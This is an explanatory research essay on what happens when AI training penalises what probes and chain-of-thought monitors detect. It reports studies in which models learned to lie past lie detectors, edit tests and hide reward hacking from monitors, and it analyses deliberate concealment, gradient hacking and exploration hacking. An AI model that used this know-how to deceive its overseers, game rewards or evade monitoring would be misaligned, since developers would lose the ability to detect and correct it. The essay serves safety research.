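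When measuring traits inside the network, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers above the one they measured. Activations at that layer could not change for a given text, so the transmission term was zero. This setup makes the selection term easier to test, but it rules out the re-encoding that could make an old probe fail.

The equation also doesn't show what causes a correlation. Less readable answers might spread because a monitor penalises readable ones, or because they happen to contain better arithmetic. The covariance could be the same in both cases, so researchers would still need the training test to tell them apart.

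### Three ways to use a monitor's reading

A monitor's reading can influence training in several ways, which put pressure on different parts of the model. Suppose developers subtract a penalty for the reading from each answer's reward, R. The effect of a small change in the weights on the expected reward has two parts:

∇E[R] = E[R·∇ln π(y)] + E[∇R].

Here ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each weight. The part with ln π(y) comes from making some answers more likely than others. The part with ∇R comes from changing the monitor's reading of an answer whose text stays the same. The two parts correspond roughly to selection and transmission in the Price equation.

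When training uses the monitor's score only as a reward, it keeps just the part with ln π(y). The monitor contributes one number per answer, with no information about which activations produced it. A network with fixed weights computes essentially the same activations every time it processes the same text, so no single update can favour unreadable activations over readable ones for the same answer. An update can only favour some texts over others, including different written reasoning, so the direct pressure is on outputs. Representations may still change, because the update alters weights that also produce the activations, but nothing in the update specifically rewards a new encoding of the same text.

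**Passing gradients through the monitor.** Developers can also include the term with ∇R, which puts pressure directly on representations. The earlier toy probe, with w = (1, 0.5, −2), gave its three activations a score of 0.67. The gradient of the score with respect to those activations is 0.67 × 0.33 × w, or about (0.22, 0.11, −0.44). Subtracting this gradient from the activations lowers the score to 0.39. In a real network, the computer traces the calculation back to the weights, so every update includes detailed information about how to lower the score. Nanda describes this as a strong signal about how to break the probe.

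A KL penalty may do little to keep a model's internals readable, because it compares outputs, not activations. If later layers compensate for a change in encoding so that the outputs stay the same, the penalty does not increase. However, the change may be narrow, and a newly trained probe might still work.

**Refitting the monitor during training.** Developers might train a new probe every 100 steps, using fresh examples from the current model. Moving a representation to another direction would then lower the probe's score only until the next refit. Only changes that survive refitting would keep earning reward, such as real honesty or an encoding that linear probes cannot read. Refitting therefore makes easy evasion less effective, but it also increases the pressure towards representing the concept in a way that cannot be probed at all. Nanda worries more about this than about training against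 a frozen probe, while acknowledging that refitting would probably make the method work better. Refitting also requires reliable labels. If people label only the deception they already recognise, the new probe will learn little about the rest.

Commenters on Nanda's post disagree about how damaging each method would be. One argues that if a model has moved its representations but a linear probe can still find them, that is only weak evidence that the model will next move them to an encoding no linear probe can read, so refitting the probe may be a reasonable bet. Nanda replies that continuing to refit and train will eventually make probing impossible.

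Another commenter thinks that using the score only as reward could be worse than passing gradients through the monitor. In their view, gradients through one probe would most likely defeat only that probe, while a way of thinking learned from reward might evade many. Nanda counters that some reward models, the networks that score answers in much reinforcement learning, already end in what is effectively a linear probe on the last layer, and that using them does not seem to have seriously harmed interpretability.

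Part of this disagreement is about what counts as strong pressure. Passing gradients through a fixed probe gives training the most detailed information about that probe, while refitting the probe applies pressure against a whole class of probes. A method can defeat one monitor very effectively and still leave others working. Nanda says he does not know how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients, or whether a new probe would work after training against a frozen one. He regards both as questions for experiments.

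### When the loop closes

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", at least for straightforward training of language models. Byrnes attributes the danger to a feedback loop. A monitor reads the model's representations, its reading changes the reward, and the reward changes the weights that produce the representations. Training can therefore improve the score by making the reading less accurate.

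The kind of monitor doesn't matter for this argument. Byrnes imagines a team of researchers who pause the model after every step, study its activations for a week and rate them for scheming from 0 to 10. If their ratings feed into the reward, the same feedback loop exists. Byrnes makes an exception for tools that let people understand a model so thoroughly that no bad thought could go undetected, but considers such tools unlikely to be achieved.

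Human compassion suggests that reward can depend on a person's beliefs without directly changing them. People can feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, even though they see and hear nothing of it. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to something inside the person's own model of the world, much as a monitor responds to activations. In this account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change to make better predictions, while reward changes what the person wants. Distress about a friend can therefore make someone want to help without directly training them to stop believing that the friend is suffering.

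A language model has no such clear division. The same weights affect both how it represents a situation and how it responds, and a reward update can change any of them. One commenter suggests restricting updates based on a monitor to the parameters responsible for desires, but adds that such parameters may not exist in current models and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less competitive.

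Byrnes first wrote that the brain-like arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the monitor, but called this oversimplified in a correction of 13 February 2026. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. Learning to predict the world would neither favour the quiet plan nor create one if none existed. But if the system happens to carry out the quiet plan, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm may also earn somewhat more reward than one that triggers it fully, so the system could reach the quiet plan through small improvements.

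The same process occurs in the worked example, where the 1% of uncaught deception is present before training begins. Separating beliefs from desires removes the direct pressure to corrupt the representations the monitor reads, but training can still select among behaviours that already differ in how visible they are. Byrnes still considers the brain-like arrangement much less obviously doomed, because reward cannot directly rewrite the beliefs that constrain which plans are possible.

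### Why some traits spread further

A habit that lowers a monitor's reading in one coding task might earn higher rewards only in that task, or in many kinds of task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. They hope these measurements will show developers which pressures to change when a misaligned trait starts to spread. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

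A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough, because it can increase reward on every task, while a local habit helps only on the tasks it suits. The variety needed grows approximately as a power of how rare the reasoning is at the start. Puria (2026) points out in *Puria's Shortform* that, in this approach, rewarding a behaviour makes the model better at it and also reinforces the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations.

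*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning without safety training. Researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more, as expected if training reinforces attention to whatever determines the score.

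Reward-seeking differs from opacity, and the o3 experiment did not test whether later versions were harder to read. But the argument about variety would also apply to evasion. If developers penalise alarms from the same monitor in every training environment, a habit that lowers the monitor's readings earns the model extra reward in all of them, so training can reinforce it more than habits that work in only one. If the monitor affects the reward in only a few environments, a general habit of evasion has less of an advantage, though a habit learned there could still carry over to similar tasks.

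## What happened when monitors were used in training?

The rewards in the worked example come from an experiment in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). Cundy and Gleave let a lie detector influence the labels used to train language models, to see whether the models would become honest or keep lying in ways the detector missed. An uncaught lie was worth 2, an honest answer 1 and a caught lie −1. Some models became honest, while others lied in more than 85% of their answers. The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, the training method and the strength of the KL penalty.

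### Labelling with a lie detector

The experiment imitates a developer who employs two kinds of labeller. Cheap labellers compare pairs of answers and prefer the deceptive one unless something alerts them to the deception. Expensive labellers recognise lies and reject them, but the developer can afford only a few of their judgements. The developer therefore trains a probe on a small set of expensive labels and runs it on the remaining answers. An expensive labeller reviews any answer the probe flags. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving the cheap labellers a "deception alarm" to consult would amount to the same scheme.

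The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each has background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the model works for an entertainment app whose internal log records that a fault led it to recommend unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and mentions a rise in usage. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it, so nobody has to judge the model's intent.

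The detector was a probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. It used the activations at the last token of each answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, about 3,250, and excluded those examples from later training. They could vary its true positive rate by moving the threshold, from about 35% with almost no false positives to 99.8% with a false positive rate of 25%.

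Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with a formula in which an answer with reward a is preferred to one with reward b with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Under this formula, an uncaught lie beats the honest answer 73% of the time. They report about 5% for a caught lie, although the formula gives 12% with a reward of −1.

Cundy and Gleave then used the labelled pairs in one of two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy, meaning the model learns from a fixed set of answers written before training. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. GRPO is on-policy, so the model learns from answers it writes during training. A reward model trained on the same labels scored those answers.

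The detector was not used after the labelling. Under GRPO, information about the detector's blind spots could reach the model only through the labels and then the reward model's predictions. The model still learned to evade the detector.

### When lying paid

With GRPO, honesty dropped abruptly as the detector became weaker. A model trained with a detector that had a 95% true positive rate lied in 8% of its answers. When the rate was below about 75%, models lied in more than 85% of their answers.

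Average rewards alone would not predict this. Suppose the detector caught lies at random, each with probability p. The average reward for lying would be

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

An honest answer gets a reward of 1, while a lie would get 2 − 3p on average, where p is the TPR. Lying would therefore increase reward only if the TPR were below 1/3. At a TPR of 70%, the average lie would get −0.1, so a model that lied more often would lose reward.

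The calculation fails because the detector's TPR is an average over the lies in the dataset, and the detector missed some lies much more reliably than others. For lying to earn more reward than honesty, the detector had to catch fewer than a third of the lies that the trained model told. GRPO met this condition by concentrating the model's answers on lies that the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave found that the resulting models were very likely to evade the detector used in labelling, so most of their lies earned a reward close to 2.

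DPO produced much less deception. At realistic TPRs, the models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave compare this with a model that merely copies the labellers, lying as often as they prefer the lie. With their figures of 73% for uncaught lies and 5% for caught ones, such a model would lie in 73% of cases at a TPR of 0 and in 5% at a TPR of 100%, with a straight line between. Three of their trained models can be set against that line:

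| Training method | Detector's TPR | Average reward if lies were caught at random | Lies expected from copying the labellers | Lies observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 17% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 34% | 93% |

The first two models lied about as often as copying would predict. The third lied almost three times as often, even though a randomly caught lie would have earned much less than an honest answer. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged which answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Errors at that rate could explain the gap between 8% and 15%, but not a rate of 93%.

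Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to exploration. GRPO tries several answers to the same question and learns which ones score well, so it can discover what distinguishes undetected lies from detected ones. DPO trains on only one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes that difference hard to isolate. However, off-policy methods such as DPO usually produce somewhat less capable models than on-policy methods such as GRPO.

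### What kept some models honest

A strong KL penalty also prevented deception. With a TPR of about 68%, the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as the penalty's weight, β, increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed, and at the lowest values the answers also became repetitive and unnatural. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a KL penalty limits how far selection can go. The penalty helps only if the reference model is mostly honest, as it was here because Cundy and Gleave started from chat models that their developer had already trained to be honest. They doubt that companies would accept a strong penalty, since training for reasoning models has moved towards ever lower values of β.

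With a TPR of about 91%, the strength of the KL penalty mattered much less. An uncaught lie still earns 2 at any TPR, so a better detector does not remove the incentive to lie. Cundy and Gleave think the penalty mattered less because uncaught lies had become too rare for the reward model to learn that they scored well. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they used a more powerful kind of reward model, trained on the true reward of each answer, GRPO generally led to more deception at the same TPR.

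Honesty that depends on what a reward model fails to learn may not last as models improve. Even at a TPR of 91%, more than 5,000 of 60,000 lies would go undetected, and a larger reward model might need far fewer examples to find the pattern. But lie detectors are more accurate on larger models, which would leave fewer undetected lies to learn from. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to show what would happen in much larger models.

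Evasion was also less complete than the alarm rate suggested. The model that lied in 93% of its answers kept almost all of those lies below the alarm threshold, but many scored much higher than honest answers did. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, but also raised more false alarms. GRPO had reinforced answers that passed at one threshold, and the model got no reward for making its lies indistinguishable from honest answers.

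The main reason to use cheap labellers is that they can tell a useful honest answer from a useless one. The experiment leaves this out because DolusChat has no measure of quality, so the only choice was between honesty and deception. The detector's task was also easy because it was trained on examples from the same dataset as the answers it later labelled. Cundy and Gleave expect the same factors to matter elsewhere, but they don't expect honesty to collapse at exactly the same true positive rate (TPR).

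### Adapted answers or altered internals?

Cundy and Gleave scored a trained model's answers by running the text through the original model and applying the probe to that model's activations. A given text therefore had the same score before and after training, so a model could lower its score only by writing different text. In terms of the Price equation, the whole change in score came from selection and none from transmission.

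The study therefore shows that training can adapt a model's outputs to what a detector misses, but not that the trained models' own activations became harder to read. A new probe on those activations might or might not have separated the models' lies from their honest answers. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that fine-tuning can also change what activation monitors detect.

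A recent experiment that used an activation monitor in training had a much better outcome. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, solve programming problems over up to three rounds of writing and testing code. The model could take shortcuts, such as deleting a failing test or hard-coding the expected outputs. The monitor was a classifier that read the model's activations as the model wrote. The researchers trained it to recognise attempted shortcuts whether or not they worked, because training should discourage failed attempts too. Hidden tests and a separate AI judge supplied the labels, and the monitor had access to neither.

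The best version of the monitor, which also used simple features of the finished code, had an AUC of 0.997. AUC is the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The researchers calculated it by comparing attempts at the same problem and averaging the results.

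When Jiang and colleagues used the activation monitor as a strong penalty in GRPO, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model kept producing honest, correct solutions, and the monitor remained accurate as the model changed.

Different incentives may explain much of the contrast with Cundy and Gleave's result. In their experiment, an uncaught lie was always worth more than an honest answer, so evading detection was the best strategy. In the programming task, a correct solution passes the same tests as a shortcut, so a model that can solve the problem gains nothing by cheating undetected. Nanda expects training against a monitor to be least dangerous in this situation.

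The starting behaviour was also artificial, because Jiang and colleagues had encouraged it with prompts, for instance by telling the model that its only goal was to make the tests report success. Under a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. Removing behaviour that prompts encouraged may be easier than removing behaviour that the model learned in training because it earned reward.

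### Penalties on written reasoning

Researchers have more experience of training against monitors that read the chain of thought. The best-known study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), describes models that OpenAI was training at the time. One of them, then the company's most advanced, had found two ways to avoid running coding tests properly and used them in nearly every training task. A monitor based on GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the model's reasoning and actions, but 60% when it could read only the actions.

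The team then made the monitor's verdict count towards the reward. They gave a less advanced model coding tasks in which it could edit the tests, though its instructions prohibited this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the edits. This measure of cheating did not depend on the monitor.

Without a penalty, the model cheated more and more during training and wrote openly about it. The monitor read only the reasoning in this experiment, and it caught almost every case. With the penalty, the model cheated less and produced more real solutions. It still cheated at a significant rate, though, and the monitor caught almost none of it. The reasoning before a cheat now looked like ordinary work on the problem.

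As in the worked example, the penalty helped at first. Early in training, the penalised model solved more problems honestly than the unpenalised model and cheated no more often. Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter, letting each model generate up to 32 solutions and keeping the first one the monitor accepted. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating became increasingly common in the penalised model's accepted solutions but stayed at the same low rate in the unpenalised model's. Midway through training, however, the filter often rejected all 32 of the unpenalised model's attempts. Developers could stop training before the penalty became harmful if they could measure cheating independently, but they can't do so in most real tasks.

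Google has since seen a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

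The drop in suspicious words greatly overstated any improvement, and a developer who tracked the vocabulary of the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining steeply. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fallen from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the 26% is a rise in solution features associated with hacking, not in confirmed hacks.

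Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning no longer affected the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the explanation that the penalty suppressed them in the other run. The comparison involves only two small runs, but unlike the OpenAI experiment, it concerns a mistake that a leading company made in its own training. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

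In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems, using a flawed grader that accepted some wrong answers. A monitor checked the written reasoning, and its verdict was part of the reward. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. A suitable reward can counteract this effect.

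The researchers then added a reward for reasoning that is informative about the answer. For each answer, it compares how likely that answer is given the reasoning the model actually wrote with how likely it is on average across 16 samples of reasoning for the same question:

ln(probability given its own reasoning / average probability across the samples).

If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% on average, the value is ln 4, or about 1.4. Reasoning unrelated to the answer gets a value near zero. With this reward, the model hacked less and its reasoning was more transparent, even though the monitor's verdict still counted.

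Anwar and colleagues show why this cannot be a complete solution. Let I be the mutual information between the reasoning and the monitored property, such as cheating, given the prompt. Reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), with I in natural units (1 unit is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. But their reward measures information about the whole answer, and reasoning can reveal a lot about an answer without revealing whether it cheats. In their experiments, the two kinds of information generally rose together.

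### Pressure on outputs can reach the reasoning

Keeping the penalty away from the chain of thought, as Google now does, may not protect it fully. Researchers have trained models with penalties that depended only on the final output and found that the reasoning changed too. The standard update shows how this can happen. Let z be the reasoning, o the output and R(o) a reward that depends only on the output. The effect of a small change in the weights on the expected reward is then

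E[R(o)·∇ln π(z)] + E[R(o)·∇ln π(o|z)].

The first part of the update makes reasoning more likely if acceptable outputs tend to follow it. Innocent-looking reasoning often leads to innocent-looking outputs, so the update reinforces both. The second part adjusts how the model writes outputs, but the model uses the same weights to write its reasoning, so a habit of leaving something out of outputs can carry over to the reasoning.

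In one experiment, a small model answered questions that came with a hint. The researchers had randomised the correct answers, so the model could score well only by using the hint. They penalised final outputs that mentioned the hint. After training, the model still relied on the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning, even though the penalty applied only to final outputs.

Another experiment had a less worrying result. The researchers penalised a model for writing a certain intermediate expression in its answer to an algebra problem, and the expression disappeared from its reasoning as well. The pressure on outputs had changed how the model worked. It could solve the problem by a different method that didn't need the expression, so the expression's absence from the reasoning did not mean that the model was concealing a step.

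Each part of the update has its own remedy. Developers can remove the output penalty from the first part, so that the penalty no longer affects the reasoning, and they can use separate models to write the reasoning and the output, so that habits don't carry over through shared weights. In a command-line task, using both remedies eliminated the effect, and the model still scored well. In the task with hints, using both reduced the model's reward almost to zero. Each remedy alone kept the reasoning readable but still reduced the reward somewhat.

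Anwar and colleagues also found that reasoning can become misleading without any pressure on it, so a developer who has never trained on the chain of thought can't assume it is still informative.

### What activations showed after the text changed

These results don't apply directly to activations. Any information that affects the answer must still be in the activations, even if the text omits it, and rewarding innocent-looking text does not directly favour encoding that information in a new way.

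Probes may therefore continue to work after the written reasoning has stopped revealing misbehaviour. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested this on open models. It first reproduced the OpenAI result by rewarding models both for completing coding tasks and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. The models could succeed honestly in one environment, built from basic programming problems, but could earn the reward only by hacking in the other, called Largest Island. They learned to hack while writing reasoning that looked harmless.

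The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from the reasoning tokens. The probes kept a high true positive rate even after the models had learned to deceive the text monitor. The network still represented something related to the hacking, in a form simple enough for a linear probe to detect, while producing reasoning that no longer revealed it. Hacking also made the activations during the reasoning less similar to those during the answer, and a monitor might be able to use this difference.

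The result supports using internal monitors alongside text monitors, since the probes still worked after training that defeated the text monitors. But the probes were held out of training, so the result doesn't show whether they would keep working if developers trained against them. Largest Island also offered no honest way to earn the reward, so the programming problems are the better test of whether a probe can distinguish cheating from honest success.

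A probe can stop working even when it plays no part in a model's training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. None of that training used the probe, but its average AUC on material unlike its own training data fell to 0.376, which is worse than guessing. Results varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

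*The Truth Was Never Gone* attributes failures like this to how truth probes are trained. Researchers often fit a probe on contexts in which the model answers truthfully. The truth and the model's upcoming answer are then the same, so the probe may learn to detect either one. If the model later starts to lie, a probe that learned to detect the upcoming answer will score falsehoods as true.

To separate the two, the researchers randomised the code in which models gave their answers. At the final layer, probes fitted only on truthful contexts had AUCs near zero, so they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes fitted on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached an AUC of 1.000. This held even for a model that had learned through reward to lie and answered falsely in every trial of the relevant test. A linear probe could still read the truth from its activations. When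 an old probe fails after training, researchers should therefore fit a new one on examples that include lies before concluding that the model's internals have become unreadable.

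## What would a model need in order to hide its internals on purpose?

The models that learned to evade a lie detector did not have to know it existed, because training searched for the evasion on their behalf. A model that hides its activations on purpose has to do the searching itself. It would need:

- a goal that detection would frustrate
- knowledge that something reads its activations
- some idea of what the monitor responds to
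- access to its own states
- control over those states
- enough spare capacity to do its task at the same time
- consistency across contexts and copies.

### A reason to hide

A model gains from hiding its internals only if detection would set back its aims, so its reason to hide depends on what those aims are. Holden Karnofsky's *3 levels of threat obfuscation* (2023) describes two kinds of aim. An AI that plays the "training game", like the sycophant in Cotra's analogy, aims for a good score in the current episode (one attempt at a task in training). A deceptively aligned AI, like the schemer, gets good scores only as a step towards a longer-term aim.

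An AI that plays the training game has a reason to hide from a monitor only if alarms lower its score. Karnofsky suggests a test based on this, in which the AI can earn a high score by misbehaving and keep the score afterwards. An AI that cares only about the score should then misbehave openly. A deceptively aligned AI might still behave well, because exposure could stop it from reaching its longer-term aim.

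Developers could accidentally give a score-seeking AI a more lasting reason to hide. Suppose they discover misbehaviour in an audit and train against it long after the episode ended. Karnofsky worries that this would teach the AI to predict how people will react later and look for ways to avoid or manipulate future audits. The result could look much like deceptive alignment, even though the AI started out caring only about its score. Audits that rely on internal monitors could have the same effect if developers penalise what the monitors detect.

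### Knowledge of the monitor

A model with a goal has a reason to hide its internals only if it expects detection to have consequences. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe a model in *Deceptive Alignment* (2019) that comes to represent its training objective and learns that training will modify it if it scores poorly. They find it plausible that enough training in diverse environments would lead a model to represent the objective fully.

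To hide its internals, a model must also know that its activations can reveal its deception. A deceptive model that doesn't know this might write harmless text but leave its activations unchanged. Internal monitors should work best in this case.

Developers would struggle to withhold this knowledge from a large language model. Hubinger thinks they might keep details of their specific tools out of the training data, but could hardly hide that such tools exist (*A transparency and interpretability tech tree*). Models can also recognise tests. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

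The model also needs some idea of what the monitor responds to, because changing the wrong activations wouldn't make the monitor less likely to flag it. Researchers disagree about how much it must know. Hubinger suspects that a capable deceptive model could evade checks with minimal knowledge of them. Knowing how a monitor works is also of little use if the model can't act on that knowledge. When Baldelli and colleagues told models how a score was computed from their activations, it rarely helped the models change the score.

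### Access and control

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "read" access to activations, which lets a model obtain information about its own internal states, from "write" access, which lets it change them. Either ability can exist without the other. For example, a person may feel themselves blushing without being able to stop, or slow their heart by breathing deeply without being able to tell by how much.

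A model would need write access to its activations, which here means being able to change them while its output stays fixed. Without this access, the model can't hide them, whatever it knows. The output has to stay fixed because any model can change its activations by writing a different answer, and that shows no control over how it represents a given answer.

A model would need to read its own activations mainly because a deployed monitor does not normally show the model its score. The model would have to judge for itself whether its activations still revealed what it was trying to hide. If it could not tell, it might succeed by luck, but it could not correct a failed attempt. Researchers in a laboratory can show the model its score, so a model that succeeds there may still fail against a monitor that gives no feedback.

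### Spare capacity

A deceptive model has to keep the information that shapes its answer in its activations, in a form that its later layers can use but the monitor can't read. This is extra work. If it took up too much of the network's capacity, the model would make more mistakes whenever it hid information, and developers could look for that drop in performance.

One result suggests that models usually have some spare capacity. Kowalski and colleagues asked a model with 27 billion parameters to think about an unrelated concept while it factorised polynomials. The instruction's effect on the model's activations weakened only slightly as the problems got harder, though it was no longer clear on the hardest ones, and the model's answers were as accurate as they were without the instruction. Disguising the reasoning that a task depends on would probably be harder than adding an unrelated thought,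 so the result is only weak evidence of how much capacity concealment would take.

### Consistency across contexts and copies

A model that usually hides its internals successfully may still reveal them sometimes. Suppose its concealment fails in 1 run out of 1,000, and the monitor flags every failure. Over 10,000 runs, there would be ten failures on average, and the chance of none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Developers would still have to distinguish the real alarms from any false ones.

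Companies run many copies of a model at once. Copies that can't communicate must each recognise when hiding matters and decide to do it. They are more likely to make the same decision because they share weights, but they receive different inputs, and one that misjudges its situation could expose the rest. A model that has to hide only once, for instance during a single decisive action, would need less consistency.

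### What selection needs instead

Selection for opacity requires variation in how readable the model's internals or answers are, a penalty that increases with readability, and enough training for the less readable variants to spread.

| Requirement | Deliberate concealment | Selection for opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to hide | A goal that detection would frustrate | A penalty that tracks readability |
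| Information about the monitor | Knowledge that it exists and some idea of what it responds to | None in the model, because the penalty carries the monitor's reading into training |
| Source of less readable internals | Access to its own states and control over them | Variation that training can act on |
| Doing the task as well | Spare capacity during each run | Less readable variants that still score well |
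| Making it last | Consistent choices across contexts and copies | Enough training to fix the habit in the weights |

Selection pressure could therefore make a model's internals unreadable even if the model is weak and has no situational awareness. Deliberate concealment requires far more of the model, but it could happen even if developers avoid the mistake of training against the monitor.

### Could a monitor read the plan to hide?

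Some researchers doubt that deliberate concealment could ever start, because a monitor might read the model's plan to hide. To hide that plan, the model would need another plan, which would also need hiding. Whichever plan the model formed first would therefore be unhidden, and if the monitor can read it, developers can catch the model before it hides anything.

This regress argument assumes that the monitor is running when the model forms the plan. Evan Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) describes a case where developers have tools that reliably detect deceptive thinking, but the tools are so expensive that they can run them only once, after training. A deceptive model that knows this can plan throughout training, before the tools are run. By the time of the inspection, it might still behave deceptively without any of the thinking that the tools detect.

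Outside training, the weights don't change, so a plan from one run can affect a later run only through something stored, such as notes the model wrote for itself. A commenter on Karnofsky's post expects that models with access to such storage might use it to preserve their goals, and might obscure the key facts if people check the storage. If nothing is stored, the model has to work out the plan again in each run, which gives the monitor another chance to read it.

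When developers read only samples, a plan that the model forms once and then follows out of habit is much easier to miss than one it forms afresh in every transcript. Suppose a plan is visible on 5 of a transcript's 2,000 tokens, and developers inspect 50 tokens at random, the number that Anthropic sampled from each coding transcript in its study of grader awareness. They will see at least one of the five tokens about 12% of the time. If the model forms the plan afresh in each of 20 transcripts, and developers sample each transcript the same way, their chance of seeing it at least once rises to 92%.

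Hubinger's solution is to run the tools throughout training, so they must use little enough compute to run at every stage. Probes do, but natural language autoencoders don't. If deception develops gradually, continuous monitoring may also only have to recognise the first signs of it, before the model becomes good at hiding. In the tech tree, Hubinger suggests that seeing a model's planning during training may be the only realistic way to understand a deceptive model.

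The monitor must also be able to detect a plan to hide. A probe trained on false answers may not respond to thoughts about monitoring, and nobody has a large collection of real plans to hide to train a better one on. A model could also hide its internals through steps that never represent hiding as a goal, as Nate Soares argues in his discussion of deep deceptiveness. The regress argument is therefore strongest against a model that reasons explicitly about the monitor every time it hides, in a form the monitor can detect.

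### Gradient hacking

Hiding during one run doesn't change a model's weights, so the model has to hide again in the next. If it could influence its own training, the effects would last. Hubinger used the term "gradient hacking" for the possibility that a deceptively aligned model deliberately acts to make gradient descent update it in a particular way. In the case of the expensive tools, the model would use training to remove the evidence of its deception while keeping the behaviour.

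Richard Ngo (2022), in another post on *Gradient hacking*, defines the term more broadly. The model must know something about where training might lead that the training algorithm doesn't use when choosing updates, and it must use that knowledge to influence its training. The effect doesn't have to be permanent, and a temporary one could still matter if it lasted until deployment. Ngo worries that models might influence which goals they develop, or mislead interpretability tools.

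Ngo acknowledges that this definition covers some harmless cases. A model might know that taking over a data centre would earn a high reward, but never try it because it has learned to obey people. Its restraint would use knowledge that the training algorithm lacks and would affect its training, but developers want models to show this restraint. Ngo later narrowed "gradient hacking" to one kind of influence and adopted "credit hacking" as the general term.

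Karnofsky says a model would need everything that deceptive alignment requires, plus an effective manoeuvre that it can carry out with "the design of its own brain". This seems hard because gradient descent also updates the weights that produce the manoeuvre, and will tend to remove it if it lowers the model's score. Ngo expects this to happen eventually, but thinks a decision based on general reasoning and knowledge of the world might survive long enough to have an effect.

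Gradient hacking could also depend on a model's ability to control its activations. Kowalski and colleagues point out that training computes gradients from activations, so a model that could change its activations might, in principle, influence its own training updates.

### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning gives a model another way to influence its training, because it can reinforce only the answers that the model produces. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, study models that strategically alter their exploration (the range of answers they try) to influence the outcome of training. Exploration hacking changes the training data, whereas gradient hacking targets how the algorithm turns data into updates.

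The formal definition has two conditions. First, on some meaningful share of the training tasks, the model almost never produces the behaviour that developers want to reinforce. Second, the model must be capable of that behaviour, which excludes models that can't do the task. Researchers could show this capability by getting the model to produce the behaviour with a similar prompt or after a small change to its weights.

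Jang and colleagues break exploration hacking down into five components, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

1. The model recognises that it is in training and that scores on its answers will change its future behaviour.
2. It tends to reason strategically about its situation.
3. It can work out an effective strategy.
4. It acts on the strategy reliably.
5. It keeps this up throughout training and gets the outcome it planned.

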